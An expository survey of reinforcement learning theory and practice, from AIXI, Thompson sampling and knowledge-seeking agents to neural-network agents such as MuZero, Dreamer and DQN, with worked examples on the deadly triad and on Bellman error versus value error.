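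The expected shortfall of this method, called Thompson sampling, goes to zero in every environment of a countable class. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps returning to the policy that is best in that environment. Any other environment that keeps its weight must eventually match the true one's predictions under the policies the agent keeps trying. A dogmatic prior can therefore slow this convergence but not prevent it. The result gives no rate of convergence and does not guarantee that the shortfall goes to zero in each individual run.

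Regret is the total expected reward an agent gives up compared with the best policy chosen with knowledge of the environment. Leike and colleagues also prove that if the agent can recover from its mistakes, and discounting meets certain conditions, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent must be able to recover because, in general environments, it can fall into a trap and never get out.

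Orseau introduced knowledge-seeking agents, which seek information instead of reward. One type maximises the expected drop in the uncertainty of its weights. Two others, Square and Shannon, seek percepts to which the mixture assigns low probability. This also leads them to new knowledge in a deterministic environment, but in a random one they can keep seeking out noise. All of these agents avoid the conflict between exploring and collecting reward because external reward plays no part in their decisions.

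Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, which combines this kind of exploration with AIXI. It normally acts like AIXI, but it explores for one effective horizon whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that a later agent, Inq, achieves strong asymptotic optimality if its horizon is bounded. Like the theoretical form of AIXI, Inq is incomputable.

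### Experiments in a small maze

These theorems describe a limit that may lie very far in the future. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), compared the agents over a much shorter time in grid mazes. The standard maze had 10 by 10 tiles, one of which held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. Walking over an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. The agent saw only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, so it could not recognise the dispenser by sight.

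The agents considered a limited set of hypotheses rather than all programs. In one version, the agent knew the maze layout and had one hypothesis for each of the 100 possible dispenser locations, all with equal weight. In the other, it also had to learn the layout and held separate beliefs about each tile. The agents planned 6 steps ahead with 600 simulated futures per decision, although the discount factor of 0.99 gave an effective horizon of 100 steps. The results are averages over 50 runs.

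With either model, AIXI practically stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze of 20 by 20 tiles, it settled at a poor dispenser and never found a more profitable one. Aslanides measured what share of the reachable tiles the knowledge-seeking agents visited within 200 steps in the standard maze (mean ± one standard deviation):

| What the agent seeks | Maze known | Each tile unknown |
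|---|---|---|
| Reduced uncertainty | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Improbable percepts (Square) | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Improbable percepts (Shannon) | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

When the agents already knew the maze, they only had to learn where the dispenser was. After finding it, the agent that sought to reduce its uncertainty wandered at random, while the other two stayed to watch the dispenser's unpredictable rewards. When each tile was unknown, the agents still had something to learn elsewhere.

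Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI, despite its better guarantee. In Aslanides's runs, it never found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. When the agent drew the hypothesis that a certain tile held the dispenser, it went there and waited until the next draw, although four steps without a reward would have ruled out the tile with more than 99% certainty. If the tile was more than six steps away, the reward was beyond the planning horizon. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per decision and a horizon of ten steps, because Thompson sampling plans with one environment at a time and so completes more simulations. Thompson sampling also beat a standard model-free agent that explored by taking occasional random actions, whose average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

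Aslanides also tested a dogmatic prior, under which the neighbouring tiles were very probably traps that would impose a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for staying put was 1 per step. The maze contained no traps, but AIXI stayed in its corner for the whole run and collected no positive reward.

Two of the results are hard to interpret. Aslanides reported in 2016 that AIXI earned considerably less when it had to learn each tile, while the 2017 paper reports that it did significantly better in that case. The Square and Shannon agents earned more than AIXI when the maze was known, which Aslanides could not explain. Bayes-optimality is consistent with this, because it concerns the average over all 100 possible dispenser locations, and every run had the dispenser in the same place. The dispenser was also the only source of noise, so an agent that sought noise collected reward by accident.

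### Is there a natural machine?

The dogmatic prior requires a universal machine that Leike and Hutter agree is unnatural, and one can object that nobody would choose it. But no one has found a definition of "natural" that settles which machines qualify. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another. The ranking required a stationary distribution over machines, and none exists.

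Another proposal is to accept only machines that can run a reference machine's programs with few extra bits, and whose programs the reference machine can also run with few extra bits. This would exclude some bad priors. For example, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which all actions look equally good to an agent with a lifetime of m steps, but this machine needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude because it needs only about seven extra bits for ε = 0.01. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the reference machine needs little more than a description of itself, ε and the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. The proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use.

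Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from relevant sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This could override many odd priors. It would override a dogmatic prior only if the data showed what happens after the forbidden actions, because the punishing environment predicts everything else at least as well as ξ does.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Under a given prior, no agent does better on average than AIXI with that prior. A network agent's shortfall from AIXI is therefore a definite number, but it depends on the universal Turing machine chosen to define the prior.

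Asymptotic optimality avoids this dependence but has a serious defect, because it judges an agent only against what is still achievable from its current situation. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an agent in a trap may earn very little, but the best policy from inside the trap would earn just as little. An agent that destroys all its prospects on the first step therefore counts as optimal. BayesExp also has to explore by taking actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If the threat behind a dogmatic prior were real, AIXI would go on collecting its modest reward, while BayesExp would eventually test the threat, lose all future reward and still count as asymptotically optimal.

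## Putting a neural network in the place of the programs

AIXI's guarantees apply to an agent that nobody can build, because it has to average over every program. One remedy is to replace the programs with something a computer can handle and keep the rest of the agent. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes reinforcement learning with deep neural networks as a step towards Hutter's theory. How much of AIXI such an agent keeps depends on what the network replaces.

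### The parts and their counterparts

Each part of AIXI has a rough counterpart in an agent built on a recurrent network, which carries a state from one step to the next.

| AIXI | Network agent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Work tape | State of the network | The tape is unlimited, while the state has a fixed size |
| Program | Weights | Programs come in all lengths, while the number of weights is fixed |
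| Dropping every program that contradicts the history | Gradient descent | Gradient descent follows a single path and can get stuck |
| Mixture of the remaining programs | Usually one set of weights | One set of weights may keep no record of the alternatives |
| Weight of 2 to the power of minus the length | Biases of architecture and training | These biases need not favour short programs |

In *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, Di Franco (2010) treats the network's state as a "bounded work tape" and its weights as the rules that update the tape. A state of 100 16-bit numbers has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ settings. This is far more than the farmer needs to remember one bit, but histories keep growing, so some different histories must eventually lead to the same state.

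Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, likewise calls the weights of a recurrent network its program. A program can run forever without printing the next percept, and no general test can identify all the programs that do. A network has the advantage of doing a fixed amount of work per step and always producing an output. Di Franco points out that this builds in a preference, absent from AIXI, for environments that are quick to compute. Weights also vary continuously. A small change to them usually changes the output only slightly, which gradient descent relies on, whereas changing one bit of a program can turn it into an unrelated one.

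AIXI has every program available from the start, whereas gradient descent starts with a single setting of the weights, often random, and gradually improves it. Özkural (2018), in *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*, notes that this is efficient but only locally optimal, which means training can end at a setting that no small change would improve, even if a very different setting would be much better. Özkural suggests combining gradient descent with evolutionary search, which tries many variants of a network.

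The lever example shows that an agent can lose reward by keeping only one hypothesis. An agent that keeps only program A, the more likely one, expects no reward from the right lever and never pulls it, even with a million pulls left. AIXI tries the right lever whenever more than four pulls remain.

A single network can still learn to predict as a mixture does if its training covers enough cases. Suppose the training data come from many pairs of levers, of which 80% behave like A and 20% like B. To predict well, a recurrent network must give a probability of 0.2 to a reward on the first pull of the right-hand lever, and a probability close to 1 on the second if the first gave a reward. These are the predictions of AIXI's mixture, except that the starting weights on A and B come from the training data instead of program length.

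The length prior has the loosest counterpart in a neural network. Özkural writes that deep learning typically lacks a principle of induction, although one may be implicit in training, which some researchers analyse as a form of compression that discards unnecessary information. Counting bits alone is misleading because a great many settings of a network's parameters compute nearly the same function. A network with a million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million bits to write down, which would give it negligible weight under the universal prior, but the function's total weight across all those settings can be much larger.

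### Environment model, value function or policy

*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) splits AIXI into a stored history, a rule that predicts the next percept from the history and an action, a step that selects the action, and a step that extends the history. AIXI's programs all belong to the prediction rule, since each is a hypothesis about the environment. A network's weights can instead represent a value function or a policy, so comparing weights with programs can hide a difference in what they represent.

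A network that models the environment leaves most of AIXI intact. The agent can still average over many networks, update the probability of each by Bayes' rule and plan with the mixture. If it does all this exactly, it is Bayes-optimal for the smaller class of environments that the networks can represent, and Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies still applies if that class contains the true environment. Özkural requires the class to be Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation, because otherwise Solomonoff's convergence theorem fails. The theorem does fail for environments outside the class, but for those inside it, a mixture keeps a similar guarantee. The total expected squared error is at most ½ · ln(1/w), where w is the true environment's starting probability. If the networks have 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, and all settings start out equally likely, this limit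 is about 2,773.

Much less of AIXI remains when the network represents the value function. The hypotheses no longer predict observations, so the agent cannot reject one for predicting the wrong picture. It can only compare each value estimate with the rewards and estimates that follow, as Bellman's equation requires. The agent still uses the equation and takes the action with the highest value, but it no longer plans or weighs environments against each other. It also has less to learn, because environments that differ only in pictures irrelevant to reward have the same Q-values, and the network never needs to tell them apart. However, if those pictures later become relevant, the agent has no model of them to use.

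The third option is a network for the policy. Hutter's equivalent definition of AIXI compares all policies by the reward they would earn in the mixture. One can keep this comparison and admit only policies that a given network can compute. The winner is the best of these policies on AIXI's own scale, but it may be far below AIXI. With 100 pulls of the levers, a network that receives no information about past pulls can expect at most 50, compared with AIXI's 59.6. A network that sees the latest reward can match AIXI, because it can start with the right lever and return to it only after a reward of 1. The comparison still involves the incomputable mixture, so practical policy networks learn from the returns they get in a real or simulated environment. (Policies also take the place of environments in AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI.)

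### Di Franco's sample of networks

Di Franco's algorithm stays close to AIXI. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environment models and preference for short descriptions, but replaces the sums over all programs with random samples (the Monte Carlo method). The models are LSTM networks, which are recurrent networks with memory cells that can hold information over many steps. Each network takes the latest percept and action as bits and outputs a probability for each bit of the next percept and action.

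Di Franco measures a network's length by the precision its weights need. A weight of 0.7312 can be shortened to 0.7 if the rounding hardly affects the output. Weights that affect the output more need more digits, which makes the network longer. The starting weight assigned to each network falls exponentially with this length, so ordinary sampling would hardly ever reach much of the class. Di Franco borrows techniques for estimating the probability of rare events to deal with this.

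After each percept, the algorithm updates the networks' weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose two networks had weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and assigned probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to the percept. The mixture's probability was 0.26, so the new weights are about 0.31 and 0.69. Over time, a few networks come to hold nearly all the weight. The algorithm then draws new networks that resemble the successful ones. AIXI does not need this step because its mixture already contains every program.

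To choose an action, the algorithm generates possible futures up to a fixed horizon, groups them by their first action, and takes the action whose group has the highest average reward. This planning is weaker than AIXI's because the later actions in each future are samples of what the agent is likely to do, whereas AIXI assumes the best action at every later step. The algorithm also does not update its estimate of the network parameters during these imagined futures. An imagined reward from the right lever would therefore not shift any weight towards program B, and the agent could miss the value of trying that lever unless the networks' own states kept track of what the pull revealed.

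Sampling also takes a lot of computation. The suggested number of networks doubles with each additional parameter, so 20 parameters would require about a million networks. Di Franco proposes building large networks from small modules to reduce the computation. The 2010 paper presents the algorithm and mentions a software prototype, but Di Franco deferred the experimental results to a second part, which was then in preparation.

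### A controller that consults a world model

Schmidhuber drops the mixture but keeps the full history and the preference for short descriptions. His agent has two recurrent networks. A large one, the world model, learns to predict the next observation and reward, and a smaller one, the controller, chooses the actions.

The world model's task is to compress the history. Its score is the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to correct its prediction errors, and a lower score is better. Suppose one network takes 8,000 bits to describe and 40,000 bits to correct its errors, while a larger one takes 30,000 and 25,000. The totals are 48,000 and 55,000, so the smaller network has the better score even though it predicts less accurately.

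Minimising this total amounts to picking the hypothesis with the highest weight under Bayes' rule and a length prior. A Bayesian mixture would keep both networks, but the second would have only 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰ of the first one's weight, so dropping it makes practically no difference. In the lever example, however, programs A and B differ by only two bits, and dropping the longer one removes the agent's reason to explore.

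Training alternates between the two networks. The controller learns from new trials while the world model stays fixed, and then the world model retrains on the extended history in what Schmidhuber calls a "sleep phase". In a simple version, the controller uses a standard method such as Q-learning, with the world model's state as part of its input. The world model keeps track of information missing from the current observation, so the controller can treat its input as a Markov state. In the example of the farmer who sees only bare earth, the world model must remember whether the last action was planting to predict the next harvest, and the controller needs the same information.

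Schmidhuber's main proposal goes further by giving the controller adjustable connections into the world model, so that it can send in signals and read the responses before and during its actions. The controller doesn't have to simulate the future step by step, and could learn to use whichever part of the world model helps. In Schmidhuber's example, the world model has learned from videos of people putting toys into boxes, and the controller must get a robot to do the same.

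The argument for this design is that a world model can shorten the program that the search has to find. If a solution takes 60 bits from scratch but only 20 bits given the world model, a search that tries short programs first has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times fewer candidates to go through. This works only if the world model contains relevant knowledge and the controller can extract it. Schmidhuber accepts that extraction may sometimes be hard, and that the controller may then learn to ignore the world model. The 2015 report leaves the experiments to separate papers.

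The controller also earns a reward for actions that produce data from which the world model learns to compress the history better. Unlike a simple novelty bonus, this reward would not keep an agent at the lever with the random pictures, because they have no regularities to learn and so bring no lasting improvement in compression.

### MuZero: planning without predicting observations

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, an agent that combines a learned model, planning and Bellman-style values. One part of its network turns the recent observations into a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. A third part estimates the value of a hidden state and suggests probabilities for the next action.

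MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. In the Atari games, training moves each value estimate towards

r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ + γⁿ·v

where r₁ to rₙ are rewards the agent actually received and v is the value that the search estimated n steps later. With n = 1, this is one sampled outcome of the right-hand side of Bellman's equation. In board games, the target is the final result. The network also learns to predict the rewards and to imitate the action probabilities that the search recommends.

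MuZero's model only has to get rewards, values and action probabilities right, so its hidden state doesn't need to reproduce the screen or the board and can leave out irrelevant detail. AIXI, by contrast, rejects any program that gets a single pixel wrong.

MuZero's model is also deterministic, so each imagined action leads to one hidden state. In the lever example, an imagined right pull can't branch into "it paid" and "it did not", so search alone could not produce a plan that depends on the result. The learned values can make up for this. If MuZero had trained on many pairs of levers in AIXI's proportions and had learned to react well, the value after a first right pull would average over both outcomes. With 100 pulls, this value would be 0.6 · 99 = 59.4. Adding the expected reward of 0.2 for the first pull gives 59.6, the same as AIXI's figure.

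MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that was given the rules, in chess and shogi, and slightly outperformed it in Go. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best previous model-free agent. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. A version designed to learn from less data reached 731% after 200 million frames per game, compared with 431% for the best model-free rival.

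Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much the planning contributed. In Go, MuZero played better with more search time, up to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the agent played well even with a single simulation, which is the same as using the policy network alone. By the end of training, the network had apparently learned much of what the search could add.

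In another test, on Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search. The new agent matched R2D2, but it learned much more slowly than MuZero and reached a far lower final score. This result favours planning over purely learned values, although it covers only one game. The test changed both the training targets and how the agent acted, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

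### Dreamer: learning from imagined experience

AIXI plans from scratch at every step. The Dreamer agents do most of their planning during training, when a learned world model generates imagined experience and a policy network learns from it. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as spreading the computation for planning over the training phase, so that the trained agent can act quickly without a search.

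The third version, DreamerV3, mastered more than 150 tasks with the same settings, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, a task that requires many intermediate steps. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that it collected them only occasionally and suggests that its recurrent network may not remember enough over long periods.

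*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. Its world model, a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters that works on compressed video frames, first learned to predict the recordings. The agent then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards. Finally, it practised inside the world model, which stayed fixed.

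During this practice, a value network learned from the imagined rewards and from its own estimates for later steps, as in Bellman's equation. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitated behaviour. This helps an agent with only one world model, because the policy could otherwise learn to exploit the model's errors.

The discount factor was 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 frames, or 17 seconds of play. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. To make up for the short horizon, Hafner and colleagues gave the agent a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks, each with its own reward. Dreamer 4 therefore did not have to discover the long plan by itself, whereas AIXI would have to work it out from the rewards alone.

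Dreamer 4 played 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from the pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3 and imitated the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the world model also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy and helped most with the hardest steps.

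Hafner and colleagues tested the world model separately by letting a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested. However, items in the player's inventory sometimes changed. The model also bases its predictions on only the last 9.6 seconds, while AIXI uses the whole history for every prediction.

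Recordings of play may also be much easier to obtain if they don't have to include the players' actions. When the world model received the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its score on a standard measure of image accuracy still improved by 85% as much as it did with all the actions.

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) moves some of the planning back to the moment of action. Its agent, Agima, uses a single model to generate images of possible futures and to reason about them. In four environments, it could plan several steps ahead without feedback and compare candidate futures. Further reinforcement learning trained it to look ahead only after a failure and to compare alternatives mainly at critical decisions. Schmidhuber had proposed something similar in 2015, with a controller that learns for itself how to use its world model.

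## Learning values from Bellman's equation with a network

MuZero and Dreamer learn values with Bellman's equation, but they also learn a model of their environment and plan with it. A model-free agent has no such model and acts on learned values alone. The standard way to learn these values is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

### From a table to a network

The Bellman optimality equation averages over every possible next state and reward, so solving it directly requires their probabilities. Q-learning uses what actually happened instead. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, it updates one entry in its table:

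Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the step size α sets how far each update moves the estimate towards it. Frequent outcomes move the estimate more often than rare ones, so the agent never needs to know their probabilities.

Suppose the farmer, with γ = ½, starts with zeros in the table and uses a step size of ½. Planting on fertile soil earns 6, so its entry moves halfway from 0 to 6 and becomes 3. Resting the poor soil then earns nothing but leads to fertile soil, whose best entry is now 3, so the target for resting is ½ · 3 = 1.5 and its entry rises to 0.75. The next planting has a target of 6 + ½ · 0.75 = 6.375, which raises its entry to about 4.69. With further rounds, the two entries approach their correct values of 8 and 4.

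The target is based on the best next action, even if the farmer then takes a different one. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning it can learn about the best policy from the behaviour of another policy. When the values are stored in a table, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

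A network with weights θ replaces the table when there are too many states to list. It predicts Q(s, a; θ), and the agent builds the target y from the reward and the network's own outputs for the next state. Training then reduces the squared difference between the two by gradient descent:

θ ← θ + α · (y − Q(s, a; θ)) · ∇Q(s, a; θ)

Here ∇Q lists how much the prediction changes with each weight. If the network predicts 3, the reward is 1, the outputs for the next state are 2 and 4, and γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 · 4 = 4.96. Each weight then moves in the direction that raises the prediction, in proportion to the difference of 1.96.

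The step treats the target as a fixed number, but in Q-learning the targets depend on the weights, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Every step that improves a prediction may therefore also move the targets. In most uses of neural networks, by contrast, the correct answers are fixed before training begins. Learning an estimate from another estimate is called bootstrapping.

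### Replay and a frozen copy

Mnih and colleagues built the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play seven Atari games from the screen and the score. It outperformed earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Its input was the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and it had one output for each possible action.

DQN stores its latest million frames of experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. Random sampling breaks up runs of successive frames, which are nearly identical. The memory also lets the agent use each experience many times. Without it, an agent that currently favours moving left would train mostly on what happens on the left, which could reinforce that preference or make the network's weights diverge. Replay requires an off-policy method because older versions of the network chose the stored actions.

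*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version of the agent that also computes its targets with a separate copy of the network. The agent keeps this target network frozen for thousands of updates, then overwrites it with the current weights, so the targets don't shift with every update. The 2015 agent beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29.

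### Remembering more than four frames

Four frames show which way a ball is moving, but an agent that sees only four frames cannot use anything that happened earlier. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced one layer of DQN with a recurrent LSTM layer. Their agent, DRQN, receives one frame at a time, and its Q-values depend on a learned summary of the history.

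Hausknecht and Stone tested DRQN on a version of Pong in which the screen went blank at random half the time. DRQN played well, although it had to work out the ball's speed from earlier frames. A DQN with ten stacked frames had the same information, because they trained DRQN's LSTM on stretches of ten steps. On nine ordinary Atari games, the recurrent layer gave no general advantage. In Frostbite, DRQN scored 2,875 and DQN scored 519, but in Beam Rider, DRQN scored 3,269 and DQN scored 6,923. When both agents trained on normal screens and then played on flickering ones, DRQN kept more of its score.

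Replay is difficult for recurrent networks because a stored state was computed with older weights and may differ from the one the current weights would produce. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness and developed a training method to deal with it in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best result on the 57 standard Atari games.

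AIXI doesn't need a learned memory, because it uses the whole history at every step. A recurrent Q-network has to learn which parts of the past to keep, using only the errors in its value estimates.

### Why the convergence argument fails

When the values are stored in a table, each Bellman update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A network has to fit the updated values, and the fit can increase errors by more than the update reduces them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a 1990s example that has only two states and one weight.

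State 1 always leads to state 2, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The approximator has a single weight w and gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. It can represent the true values exactly, with w = 0. Suppose the agent updates only state 1, with γ = 0.99, a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1. The prediction is 1 and the target is 0.99 · 2 = 1.98, so w rises to 1.098. This raises the prediction by 0.098 but the target by 0.194, so the gap between them widens from 0.98 to about 1.08. Each update multiplies w by 1.098. After 10 updates w is about 2.5, and after 100 about 11,500.

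If state 2 leads back to itself, updates there push w down, because the prediction of 2w exceeds the target of 1.98w. Each one changes w only about a twenty-fifth as much as an update to state 1. An agent that follows the environment's own dynamics would visit state 2 far more than 25 times for each visit to state 1, so w would shrink to zero. If both states are updated equally often, w still grows. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the correct answer in such an example a "repelling equilibrium", because the updates drive the weight away from it.

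A frozen target network slows the growth but doesn't stop it. While the target stays at 1.98, w settles at 1.98. The next copy raises the target to 3.92, so w roughly doubles with every copy and reaches 926 after ten.

The failure requires three conditions, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Leemon Baird published an example in 1995 with six states, in which five outer states all lead to one inner state, and training on all six equally often makes the weights grow without limit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, any two of the conditions are safe together. This explains why TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that reached the level of the best human players, avoided the problem: it used a network and bootstrapping but learned on-policy from its own games. The rule holds for linear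 approximators like the one above, but it does not always hold for neural networks. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network's non-linearity is a separate source of instability, even with on-policy data.

The two-state example also shows that value learning can need more than a grain of truth. AIXI's predictions become accurate along its own path if its class contains the true environment. In the example, the class of value functions contains the true one, but learning still fails. The class lacks Bellman completeness, which requires the Bellman update of any function in the class to also be in the class. Updating the values w and 2w gives 1.98w for both states, and no single weight can represent two equal values other than zero. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) derives guarantees for value learning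 under this condition. A larger network doesn't automatically satisfy it, because the class must also contain the update of every function added to it.

### How often values diverge in practice

*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that after the negative results of the 1990s, most researchers worked with linear approximators until DQN succeeded with all three ingredients at once. Van Hasselt and colleagues so measured how often this combination fails. They ran 336 variants of DQN three times on each of 57 Atari games. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100, and any larger estimate had to be wrong.

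With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced such impossible values. Estimates often passed a million, but they never became infinite and usually came back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly when it has a second adjustable weight, with values that first explode and then return to zero.

Target networks made impossible values much rarer, and so did correcting the bias that comes from taking a maximum over uncertain estimates. For example, if two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and estimating that action's value with another. Building targets from several real rewards before using an estimate also helped. Larger networks were less stable, which surprised van Hasselt and colleagues because larger networks can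 store the values of different states more independently.

### Updates with a proof

Later work has found versions of the method that provably converge. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved convergence for linear Q-learning with a modified target network and a penalty on large weights. Because of the penalty, the values it converges to are not exactly those of the original equation. Another variant, which uses a target network and limits the size of the estimates, is also provably stable. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), halving its error takes roughly four times as much data, until the error reaches a minimum set by what the approximator can represent. The same work describes the theory of Q-learning with function approximation as incomplete.

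Gallici and colleagues study non-linear networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs inside a layer so that their overall size stays bounded whatever the input. In the two-state example, w grows because the value of state 2 changes twice as fast as the value of state 1. If both values changed equally fast, each update would multiply w by 0.999, so it would slowly shrink. They prove that with a wide enough normalised layer and a small penalty on large weights, learning converges even with off-policy data and without a target network or a replay memory.

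Gallici and colleagues' agent, PQN, stayed stable on Baird's example. On Atari, it matched the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate descendant of DQN, about 50 times faster, though it used somewhat more game frames. The theorem guarantees that the weights settle, but the researchers note that the resulting values can still be wrong.

Another approach is to minimise the Bellman error directly, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation. Gradient descent then changes the prediction and the target together, instead of moving the prediction towards a target that keeps changing. Lee and Yang (2026) prove in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* that, for linear approximators, a suitable form of this method reaches a stationary point, whereas ordinary repeated updates may never converge. There can be several such points, because the maximum over actions makes the error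 surface uneven.

Chance outcomes can also bias the learned values. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, with γ close to 1. The action's correct value is about 1, but each sampled outcome differs from it by about 1, so the squared error is about 1 even when all the values are correct. The method can remove this error by wrongly giving both next states a value of 1. Avoiding the bias requires two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, which a simulator can supply but ordinary experience rarely does.

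### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Even in a deterministic environment, satisfying the equation more closely need not make the values more accurate. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied this for a fixed policy. If Δ is the error in a value estimate, then

Bellman error = Δ(now) − γ · average Δ(next)

When a network's value estimates for successive states are wrong in the same direction, the errors largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a network that overestimates every value by 100 has a Bellman error of only 1. A network whose estimates are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has the same average Bellman error, though its values are a hundred times more accurate. At this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

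Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose all rewards are zero and the data contain only one transition, from state 1 to state 2. Values of 99 for state 1 and 100 for state 2 satisfy the equation, since 99 = 0.99 · 100, but both should be 0. The equation has a unique solution only if the agent checks it at every state the policy might reach.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots whose movements involve no chance. The networks had to learn the value of an expert policy from a million recorded steps. Noise altered the expert's actions in some recordings but not in others. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, moved predictions towards temporarily frozen targets, as DQN does. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the value error, as a fraction of the average true value.

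| Robot and noise level | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Frozen targets: Bellman error | Frozen targets: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

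Frozen targets gave more accurate values than minimising the Bellman error directly on every noisy data set, although their Bellman errors were about 5 to 7,000 times as large. Direct minimisation worked reasonably well with on-policy data. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the success of frozen targets to generalisation. They argue that with frozen targets the network has to give sensible values for situations missing from the data while it is still learning, whereas direct minimisation can adjust those values freely to make the equation balance.

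Given this finding, later methods change what they measure. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) multiplies the Bellman error by a set of test functions before averaging it. Every such average is zero when the values are correct, and one outcome per action is enough to estimate it. The test functions must be varied enough to detect a wrong value function. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead corrects a finished value function by adjusting states with the same prediction as a group, so it cannot separate states within a group. If a network predicts 5 for two equally common states that are worth 2 and 8, the correction leaves both at 5.

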